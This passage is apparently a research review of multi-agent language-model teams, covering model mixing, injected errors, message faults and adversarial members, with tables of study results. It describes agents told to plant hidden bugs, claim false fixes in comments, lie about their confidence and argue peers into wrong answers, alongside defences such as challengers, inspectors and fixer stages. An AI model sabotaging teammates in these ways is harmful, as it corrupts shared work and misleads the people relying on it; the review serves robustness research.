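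Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models were incompatible. They suggest that models from different families organise and phrase information differently, so some of it gets lost when one agent passes it to the next. As evidence, they note that teams with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for teams using one model throughout, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

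The results for other teams suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Some of these teams differ from Best of Breed in only one component, so comparing them with it serves as a replacement experiment. Coverage is the share of guideline-recommended types of examination and test that the gathering agent requested.

| Change to Best of Breed | Coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 67.7% |
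| Claude 3.5 Sonnet interprets | 0.45 | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnoses | 0.45 | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B diagnoses | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B gathers | 0.82 | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathers | 0.80 | 73.2% |

Replacing only the gathering agent recovered more than half of the gap, even though the resulting teams still combined three different models. GPT-4o gathered the information in four of the six teams with three different models, but in only one of the seven single-model teams they were compared with. The mixed teams' lower median may therefore reflect a weak gathering agent as much as the mixture of models.

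Bedi and colleagues scored the gathering step by dividing coverage by the number of tests requested, and GPT-4o won because this ratio rewards ordering few tests. Across all systems, the ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). They required coverage above 0.5 to rule out agents that ordered too few tests, and GPT-4o had reached 0.64 in the first phase. In the Best of Breed team, its coverage fell to 0.46, which would have disqualified it.

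The choice of diagnosis agent had a different flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash was chosen for its score on cases where it had also gathered and interpreted the information itself. That score measured the whole process, so it gave little indication of how well the model would diagnose from another model's notes.

Compatibility may still explain part of the result. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had gathered and interpreted the information, it was only 1.5 points worse than GPT-4o at diagnosis. When Claude or Llama had gathered the information, teams with Gemini as the diagnosis agent were about 3 points worse than teams with GPT-4o, although the teams' interpreting agents also differed. This fits the idea that a model works better from its own notes, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. A direct test would give one diagnosis agent the same findings worded by different models, to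 separate the effect of wording from that of missing information.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues came closer to measuring compatibility between models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). They had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another write the last, for every pairing of nine models. On a test of following instructions, the success rate changed by between −8 and +13 points compared with the second model writing every turn. But about 70% of the variation on each of their two tests came from general tendencies of the first and second models. The remaining 30% or so came from the particular pairing or from noise, so compatibility between specific models seems real but limited, at least in ordinary conversations.

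Mixing models is not harmful in itself. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three AI doctors with identical instructions discuss cases. On rare diseases, a panel with models from three companies ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best single-model panel. On a second benchmark, it led by one case out of 165. Unlike in Bedi and colleagues' pipeline, each doctor on a panel can supply what the others miss.

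Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, give conditions under which choosing models one step at a time finds the best team. The better model for a step must remain better whichever models perform the other steps, and improving one step must never harm another. The whole system must also improve as each step does. They acknowledge that the conditions on individual steps can fail, so their method tries each candidate model inside the working system, where another model judges how well each step went.

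In one of their examples, the system had to find an arithmetic problem in a long table and solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but sometimes solved it incorrectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes picked the wrong problem but made no mistakes in solving it. With Claude finding the problem and Gemini solving it, the system answered every question correctly. This team also combined the best model for each step, but here doing well at the first step meant giving the second exactly what it needed.

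Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, likewise chose models for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting by replacing them inside a running system. They tested each replacement model in all 16 combinations of original and replacement. The teams they assembled from the resulting Shapley values beat the best single model on four of seven kinds of task, equalled it on two and did worse on mathematics. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, as did Bedi and colleagues, so the models that did best are out of date. Their results still support choosing a model by how the whole team performs with it.

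## What happens when one agent makes mistakes?

A faulty agent can barely lower a team's score or cut it by more than half. The loss depends mainly on whether another agent gets a chance to correct the error and has something better to replace it with. In the best-known experiments, Huang and colleagues concluded that hierarchical teams resist errors best. They mainly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Experiments from 2026 support only part of their conclusion.

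### Two ways to make an agent err

AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions. The model reads the agent's profile to identify its task, lists mistakes in that task that the other agents are unlikely to notice, and writes a new profile that includes those mistakes.

AutoInject, which corrupts messages, also uses a language model to write the errors. Its two settings are P_m, the chance that a message contains errors, and P_e, the share of wrong lines in each faulty message. Suppose an agent sends ten messages of 20 lines each, with P_m = 0.4 and P_e = 0.2. On average, four messages will contain four wrong lines each, for a total of 16 wrong lines out of 200.

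Rewriting an agent's instructions gives much less control over its error rate than AutoInject does. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents did so in only 1.6% of lines on average. With a target of 40%, the average was 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0 to 90%. They therefore used AutoInject for all their experiments on the amount and type of error.

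### Six systems and four tasks

The experiments covered six existing systems, two for each of three structures. The table also gives each system's score on programming problems with GPT-3.5, before and after AutoInject added errors to a fifth of the lines in every message, as it does by default.

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Intact score | Score with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
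| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One of two debaters | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 |

The programming task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The other tasks were 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences that require common sense to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers, where the team had to match human judgments of which was better. Self-collaboration and SPP only did the programming task, so the other three tasks had just one system with a linear structure and one with a flat structure.

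The next table shows how many points each structure lost, averaged over the tasks.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | GPT-3.5, AutoInject | GPT-4o, AutoTransform | GPT-4o, AutoInject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |

In the paper's conclusion, Huang and colleagues instead give losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical structure. These match the relative losses for GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 53.0 with the system intact to 46.6 with AutoTransform (12.1%) and 48.1 with AutoInject (9.2%). The 5.5 figure is the average loss in points across both models and both methods.

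They attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so the judge always has an answer from a debater that nobody has altered. The programming scores suggest that this second answer matters more than the hierarchy. MAD lost only 8.5 points, but AgentVerse lost 23.2, exactly as many as the linear MetaGPT. (AgentVerse did lose a smaller share of its intact score, 32% compared with 46%.)

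The six systems also differ in their prompts, number of agents and tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating it with two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, every agent exchanged answers with all the others. On the arithmetic questions, the team with a leader lost 6 or 8 points, depending on the method, and the team without one lost 8 or 12. There were only 50 questions, so the team with a leader lost three or four answers and the team without one lost four or six.

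The hierarchical systems also lost the least with Llama 3.1 70B. They lost 9.2 points with AutoTransform and 20.5 with AutoInject, while the other structures lost at least 35. But the flat systems lost more than the linear ones with AutoInject (40.2 points versus 35.1), so which of those two loses more depends on the model and the type of intervention.

Adding agents in a line gave little protection against mistakes. AutoInject lowered the performance of a single GPT-3.5 agent by 16.3 points and that of the linear teams by about the same amount, 17.4 points.

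### Which errors do the most damage?

Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging chatbot answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, whereas a translation with one wrong word keeps most of its score. Judging scores also had less room to fall, because the intact GPT-3.5 teams scored 46%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among win, tie and lose.

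To see whether frequent or severe errors matter more, Huang and colleagues varied both settings of AutoInject on the programming task. These are average scores for the six GPT-3.5 systems:

| Share of messages with errors (P_m) | Share of wrong lines in each (P_e) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 53.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 47.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 39.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 22.8 |

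When both settings started at 0.2, tripling the number of faulty messages did more harm than tripling the number of errors in each. Doubling either one had about the same effect, giving a score of about 53. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other agents easily notice a message full of errors and ask for a correction. This would also explain why severe errors did so much harm when every message was faulty, since AutoInject then corrupted the corrections too.

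Semantic errors lowered the average score more than syntactic errors did, to 39.1 compared with 47.8. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, while a semantic error leaves a program that runs but does the wrong thing, such as starting a count at 1 instead of 0. Syntactic errors barely lowered Self-collaboration's score (from 76.2 to 75.6) because it runs the code through a compiler, which catches them. SPP and AgentVerse did slightly worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

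The agents also relied too much on what other agents wrote about the code. In one example, a team found a bug when the code had no comments but missed it after the faulty agent claimed in a comment to have fixed it. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

AutoTransform lowered scores by an average of 18.2 points for GPT-4o teams and 11.4 points for teams using the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make hidden mistakes, and the unaltered GPT-4o agents did not catch enough of them to compensate.

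### When an added error improves the result

Some teams did better with errors than without. This happened with AutoInject in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, and with AutoTransform in only one. All of these teams were flat or hierarchical.

In one case, an injected error led a team to fix an error it had already made. Camel's Assistant had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence that returned the wrong first number. AutoInject added a second error just below the first. Camel's other agent, the User, noticed the new error and asked for a correction without mentioning the old one. The Assistant looked at the code again and fixed both. Without the injected error, the team would have had no reason to recheck the code and would have kept the original error.

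The team's score rises even though the intervention made the Assistant's message worse, because the team more than compensates for the damage. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the Assistant harmed the team's performance when it worked normally.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation for MAD. Its debaters use the same model and can get stuck repeating themselves, so a large error may push the discussion in a new direction. The evidence for this is weaker. The biggest improvement, 12.1% for MAD with GPT-3.5, came from the task with only 80 chatbot comparisons. Eight of the ten improvements with AutoInject were on that task or on translation, where errors did little harm on average. AutoInject lowered the translation score of the GPT-4o teams by only 0.1 points, so one would expect some teams to score above their intact level by chance.

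### More discussion, and faulty instructions

Without injected errors, Camel's two agents spent an average of 9.31 rounds on programming problems they solved and 9.79 on those they failed. With errors, the averages were 8.89 and 11.57. The extra rounds on failed problems suggest that the agents detected a problem and kept trying to fix it, but could not. However, the solved and failed groups contain different problems in the two conditions, because the errors made the agents fail some problems they had solved before.

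In most experiments the faulty agent was the one doing the work. Huang and colleagues also altered agents that give instructions. Camel scored 25.3 on programming with a faulty User, which assigns the steps, and 29.3 with a faulty Assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

The paper concludes that errors by agents that assign tasks do more damage than errors by agents that carry them out. This is plausible because a worker has little reason to doubt its instructions, but the differences amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164. The comparison may also mix two methods, because the paper attributes all four scores to AutoTransform but reports the same scores for the Assistant and the engineer under AutoInject.

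A test with two faulty agents gives some further support. On the arithmetic questions, AgentVerse scored 16 when AutoTransform altered only the solver, 14 when it also altered the critic, and 2 when it altered the planner instead of the critic. With AutoInject, the scores were 20, 14 and 12, and the last two differ by a single question.

### Two repairs

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of making teams more resistant. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile to question the results it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors it finds. These are the programming scores for Self-collaboration with GPT-3.5:

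| Repair | No added errors | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both repairs, the team recovered 96.4% of the points it had lost to AutoTransform:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 0.964

The Challenger worked well on its own, even though it adds no agents or information. The other agents ran on the same model as the coder, so they could already recognise many of its mistakes, but their role prompts didn't include an instruction to look for them. An inspector needs an extra model call for every message, and its usefulness may depend on whether it can check claims against evidence or only reread the text.

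Self-collaboration is a linear team, the kind that had seemed most fragile. These repairs removed almost all of the damage without changing the order of the work, so much of the fragility must have come from a lack of checking.

### Does the advantage of hierarchy survive?

Newer experiments show that the advantage Huang and colleagues found for hierarchical teams over linear ones is not a general rule. A linear team with a repair stage can withstand a faulty agent almost completely, while a hierarchy whose top agent has no other source of information does no better than a linear team. Their explanation, that errors do less damage when a later agent can compare them with another answer, has held up better.

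McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct retest in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*. They rebuilt MetaGPT's chain of five agents (a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester) and gave it HumanEval problems. They instructed the faulty engineer to insert subtle bugs, such as inverted comparisons, into code that still ran. It tried to hide its mistakes but, unlike an adversarial agent in a debate, did not argue for them.

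In one version of the chain, the tester wrote a report that no other agent acted on, so the engineer's code was final. In the other, the tester could pass its report to a "Fixer", which rewrote the code. Messages still went one way, and every agent in a team used the same model. The table shows how many percentage points each team lost when its engineer was faulty.

| Model | Without a Fixer | With a Fixer |
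|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 |

Larger models did more damage in the faulty role, just as GPT-4o had done more than GPT-3.5, although the trend is not perfectly regular for Gemma. But larger models were also better at repairing the damage. With the largest Qwen model, a Fixer reduced the loss from 53.7 points to 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164.

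McAllister and colleagues argue that linear teams looked fragile because they lacked a correction stage, not because they were linear. Their result supports this for short programs. The comparison with the older study by Huang and colleagues is inexact, though, because they list a tester as the final agent in both of their linear systems, so those systems may have been able to correct some errors.

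HumanEval also makes repair easy. The intact Qwen team solved 97.6% of the problems, so the Fixer could probably have written most of the programs from the problem statement alone. A bug in a large software project would be harder to find and fix. The experiment does not cover models above 27 billion parameters or a faulty architect, whose bad design the Fixer might trust.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from MAS-FIRE, a study in which Jia and colleagues injected faults into three kinds of team. Designs with a feedback loop neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused a linear pipeline to collapse. Stronger models did not always make the teams more robust.

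### When messages are lost or damaged

An agent can do its work correctly and still pass on bad information if its message is cut short, delayed or lost. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these faults on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum use, software engineering and office work. They ran three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, in three kinds of team.

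In the "Sequential" team, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the final decision. The "Flat" team had the same chain plus a direct link from the worker to the final agent. In the "Hierarchical" team, one supervisor gave a task to one worker and checked the evidence the worker returned.

Across 15,882 faults, the Flat team succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The two studies use these labels differently, so this result only seems to reverse the earlier ranking. The Flat team was a chain with a bypass, not a group in which every agent talks to every other. The Hierarchical team had only one worker, so its supervisor, unlike the judge in MAD, never saw a second answer.

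The bypass explains nearly all of the difference. When the message carrying the worker's evidence to the next agent went missing, the Flat team's success rate was about 67 points higher than either of the other teams', because the direct link still delivered the evidence. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence, the gap was less than 1 point. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the evidence message, so the large overall gap partly reflects where the experimenters placed the faults.

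Some teams could also replace lost information by looking it up again. In the website administration tasks, the agents fetched data in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which Sequential and Hierarchical teams using DeepSeek had lost a fetched result. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs with no later table failed.

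Changing the model helped much less than changing the route, since even a better model cannot use evidence it never receives. Among 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the Flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

Partial messages were harder to detect than missing ones. Among the failures with full records, 76.2% of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by a lost evidence message. In one case, a message arrived in the right format but without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the scoring also required the evidence to support the answer. A failure caused by a partial message therefore doesn't always mean the answer was wrong.

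The harm also depended on the task. In the Flat team, altering the content of the evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software engineering runs. Leaving out part of the evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software engineering runs to fail.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a repair that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. In a small test of the Sequential team, this raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18 when only the original message was corrupt. The number stayed at 0 when the same fault also affected the newly fetched evidence, because the team still had no clean copy to use.

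### Where the error enters

The position of the faulty agent can matter more than the overall shape of the team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a false but plausible notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. The claim reached every agent in five of six common frameworks for building teams, a set that included MetaGPT and Camel, even though some of these teams had reviewers.

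Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, had a central agent connected to all the workers. In both, an error that began with the central agent spread to 100% of the team, while one that began with a worker spread to only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A central agent can therefore contain a worker's mistake but not its own. Most of the experiments by Huang and colleagues altered a worker or debater, which favours a hierarchy.

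Xie and colleagues model the spread by giving each message a fixed chance β of passing on the error. If k colleagues already repeat the claim, the probability that an agent adopts it in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)^k

With β = 0.37, the fitted value for teams in which everyone communicates, one such colleague gives a probability of 37% and three give 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. Repetition makes a claim more likely to spread even if each agent is fairly sceptical. The formula simplifies by treating each message as an independent attempt, whereas an agent might become suspicious after seeing several identical claims. These experiments measure belief in the notice, not whether the team failed its task.

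In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements of individual agents to predict how an error will spread. They run the same task with and without an error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. If three agents in a chain pass on 80%, 50% and 90% of a change, the simplest version of the method predicts that 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of it will reach the end. If the change can reach the end by several routes, the method adds the contributions from each.

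The predicted and measured sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across six kinds of team and three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a regression that did not follow the routes. The calculation needs to include where the error enters and which agent's output counts as the result, because the same topology can be robust to one error and fragile to another.

Combining several inputs can also cause errors. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests whether a requirement stated early survives until the end. An agent that merges messages from several others tends to drop a requirement that only a minority of them mention. This can't happen in a chain, where each agent has only one predecessor. How the agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation in whether information survived.

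### Errors that nobody injected

All of these experiments introduce faults on purpose, but Kim and colleagues analysed the errors that teams of 2025-era GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models made without deliberate interference. Teams with an orchestrator had the lowest rates of some errors. They left out necessary context 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 24.1% for independent agents. They also contradicted themselves less often.

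Kim and colleagues reported "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work results from coordination failures, not of how much wrong answers increase. They also found that teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

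Lower amplification did not lead to more successful teams either. Centralised teams completed 46.3% of tasks and decentralised teams 47.7%, while a single agent completed 46.6%. In a regression on 260 configurations, amplification had no significant effect on success after accounting for other features of coordination (p = 0.658). The regression could hardly have isolated such an effect, because it used one amplification value for each topology, and the topologies also differ in cost, number of messages and many other ways.

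Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, emphasises a narrower association, between amplification and worse results on tasks that a single agent already does well. This association remained significant after an adjustment for the similarity of results within each benchmark (p = 0.030). In the preprint, however, it was not among the three effects that remained significant after a correction for testing 19 effects at once. An orchestrator seems to catch some natural errors, but these data do not show that this makes a centralised team more successful than a decentralised one.

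## What happens when one agent works against the others?

An adversarial agent can lower a team's score by casting a wrong vote, arguing the others out of a right answer, or exploiting a rule that gives it extra influence. In debates among 2024 models, a single agent defending a wrong answer could cut the group's accuracy by more than half. Newer models seem harder to argue out of a right answer, but some ways of combining agents' work still let one adversary do great damage.

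### Debates with one adversary

Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates among three agents, all using the same model. One agent, the adversary, defended a wrong answer it had been assigned, and the other two were honest. They ran each test five times on 100 multiple-choice questions.

Two measures track the adversary's success. The change in majority accuracy is

ΔAcc = majority accuracy in the last round − majority accuracy in the first round

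Agreement with the adversary is the average share of the other agents that give the same answer as it does. Its change is

ΔAgr = agreement in the last round − agreement in the first round

If accuracy falls while agreement with the adversary rises, the honest agents are probably switching to the adversary's answer. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell by 0.296 and agreement rose by 0.275. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 0.06, but agreement also fell, by 0.10.

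The table gives the MMLU results for the first and last rounds, in per cent.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Honest agents' own accuracy | Agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6 → 26.0 | 61.6 → 33.5 | 32.5 → 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 → 18.8 | 54.6 → 27.4 | 20.1 → 59.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 59.0 → 35.8 | 64.6 → 44.7 | 23.7 → 43.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55.0 → 46.4 | 61.4 → 53.2 | 35.5 → 45.3 |
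| GPT-4o | 81.0 → 75.0 | 85.0 → 83.5 | 33.5 → 23.5 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, honest agents that had switched to a wrong answer did not switch back, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Larger groups were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the honest agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped with most models, but not all.

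### A lost vote or a lost argument?

An example shows how much the adversary's vote alone can cost. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If one agent always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are:

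0.8² = 0.64

The team's accuracy has fallen from 89.6% to 64%, although the adversary has persuaded nobody. If its arguments also reduce each honest agent's accuracy to 70%, and the agents' errors remain independent, the team's accuracy falls to 0.7², or 49%. The lost vote accounts for 25.6 of the 40.6 percentage points lost, and persuasion accounts for the other 15.

Comparing a team that has an adversary with one that doesn't therefore mixes the two effects. To isolate the effect of the adversary's messages, an experimenter can compare the honest agents' own final accuracy in a debate where they read those messages and in one where the adversary still votes but its messages are hidden from them. The honest agents can change one another's minds in both debates.

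The middle column of the MMLU table gives a rougher version of this comparison, because it excludes the adversary's vote but includes no debate without the adversary's messages to compare against. GPT-3.5's honest agents lost 28.1 points between the first and last rounds, close to the 27.5-point rise in agreement with the adversary. Persuasion therefore probably caused most of the loss, though some of it could be due to conformity that would have occurred without an adversary.

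For GPT-4o, the honest agents lost only 1.5 points while the majority vote lost 6, probably because the adversary gave fewer correct answers over time. It was supposed to defend a wrong answer from the start, but it gave the right one on 33% of questions in the first round and 16% in the last, so the majority lost some correct votes. This also helps explain why agreement fell, since the honest agents mostly stayed with the right answer while the adversary moved away from it. ΔAcc removes the effect of the adversary's vote only if the adversary votes the same way throughout.

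*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) repeated this attack on GPT-5.4-nano, a small 2026 model, with three agents and two rounds. It compared final accuracy with and without the adversary, so its figures include the effect of the lost vote. Accuracy fell from 83% to 80% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 67% to 66% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. It fell from 83% to 66% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

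Even the 17-point fall on TruthfulQA is smaller than the fall caused by the lost vote alone in the worked example. Losing the vote probably matters less in real debates because copies of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the two honest agents often agree and outvote the adversary. These results could occur without any persuasion. They come from one run on 100 questions per test, so the differences of one and three points could easily be chance.

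### Routers, debates and merged models

An adversary doesn't need to persuade the other agents if the system sends it the whole question. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different field. They tested eight ways of combining the models on ten benchmarks covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

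Two of the systems use a router, a program that picks one model to answer each question. In two others, the models exchange text, either by debating or giving feedback. Of the remaining four, two combine the models' scores for each possible next token, and two merge the models' weights into a single model.

The experimenters made malicious models in four ways, but they tested only two of these models, both produced by training, on all eight systems. The table shows the average of the ten benchmark scores for whichever of the two did more damage.

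| System | How it combines the models | Five models | With the malicious sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Router | Picks one | 60.7 | 52.2 |
| Graph Router | Picks one | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Text Debate | Exchanges text | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Text Feedback | Exchanges text | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Logit Contrastive | Combines token scores | 43.8 | 40.6 |
| Logit Average | Combines token scores | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| DARE TIES | Merges weights | 61.1 | 58.2 |
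| Greedy Soup | Merges weights | 54.7 | 54.7 |

The routers lost the most because no other model can correct the one they pick. Another type of malicious model, tested only on routers and text systems, lowered Graph Router's average by about a third, to 36.4. None of the four types brought the debate below 54.2.

Yang and colleagues conclude that "deeper" collaboration, through token scores or weights, is more robust. This holds for Logit Average and for Greedy Soup, which adds a model only if it improves the result, but Logit Contrastive and DARE TIES lost about as much performance as the text systems. The whole loss for DARE TIES came from one benchmark of problems about graphs, where its score fell from 51.8 to 14.5.

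The comparison also increases the number of models from five to six, which can affect the result whether or not the added model is malicious. On one test of following instructions, the debate's score rose from 43.8 to 61.4 when the sixth model had a malicious prompt. Comparing this result with one from a debate that includes a harmless sixth model would separate the effect of the malicious prompt from the effect of adding a model.

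### Byzantine agents

Computer scientists call a participant in a network Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different participants. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. In the classical version of the problem, agreement is guaranteed only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

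In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round. This includes both faulty and adversarial agents, which the other agents can't tell apart.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of language models far exceed the classical limit. Their teams of seven kept working with six "malicious" members. On ten arithmetic problems, a fully connected team of this kind reached the right group answer 90% of the time.

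However, the six malicious members were often right. If they had always been wrong, at most one agent in seven, or 14.3%, could have been right at the start. The actual share was 62.9%. The experimenters had paired strong models with weak ones, such as GPT-4o mini with GPT-3.5, so the malicious agents appear to have been weaker models making ordinary mistakes.

The comparison with the classical limit is also misleading, because that limit concerns what a team can guarantee whatever the traitors do, and an average score on ten problems does not provide such a guarantee. Language-model agents can also work out an arithmetic answer for themselves, whereas a general in the classical problem cannot independently find out which plan the others have chosen.

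Zheng and colleagues proposed making teams more reliable by having each agent state its confidence and adopt the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. Lee and colleagues tested this rule against adversaries that sent wrong answers and always claimed full confidence, and compared it with their own method. In their method, each agent ignores the others' stated confidence, scores their answers itself, discards some of those it scored lower than its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

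The table shows the strong honest agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in fully connected teams of seven.

| Strong honest agents | Other agents | Test | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × GPT-4o mini | 2 × GPT-3.5, 1 adversary | 100 mathematics problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 4 × GPT-5 | 2 × GPT-4o, 1 adversary | 30 common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
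| 4 × GPT-5.6-sol | 3 adversaries | Mathematics competition (HMMT 2025) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Even GPT-5.6-sol, by far the newest of these models, lost nearly all its accuracy under the rule that agents follow whichever answer is stated with the most confidence, because the adversaries lied about their confidence. The adversaries didn't argue, so the result is little evidence of how easily the model changes its mind in an argument.

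In the GPT-5.6-sol test, neither method improved on a simple majority vote before any discussion. That vote would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents were already right on every problem. Scoring answers also takes many model calls. Each agent makes one call to answer and two more in every round, so seven agents and six rounds require 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question. The extra calls may be worthwhile when honest agents are often wrong at first, since they can then learn from one another.

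In this method, each agent discards at most the F lowest-scoring answers, where F is the largest number of Byzantine agents that any reliable agent hears from. This mathematically guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent's answer.

Discarding answers could also split the team into groups that no longer influence each other. To prevent this, the network must be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one contains an agent with r or more links to agents outside its own group.

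The guarantee is about the scores that answers receive and does not ensure that the answers are correct. An adversary whose wrong answer looks convincing can get a high score and pass the filter, so the method still depends on how well the honest models judge answers.

### Does compromise protect a team?

An agent's reluctance to follow any one teammate can protect it from an adversary but also keep it from learning from an expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied both effects in teams with no assigned roles. In two of the tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. The researchers scored each ranking by how far its items were from their positions in an expert ranking.

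When one of four agents had the expert information, the team did not make full use of it. Even when teams knew who the expert was, their error was 82% higher than the expert's alone on the Moon task and 59% higher on the sea task. Agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's position and their own. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert (a correlation of 0.55), but on the sea task the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

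The paper also reports shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% on five question-answering benchmarks, but these are measured against an ideal team that always follows whichever member is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the ideal team would score 47.5%. The real team scored 28%, so it failed to use some of what its members knew, but it almost matched its best member's 29%. It reached 36% when it knew which member was best informed on each question.

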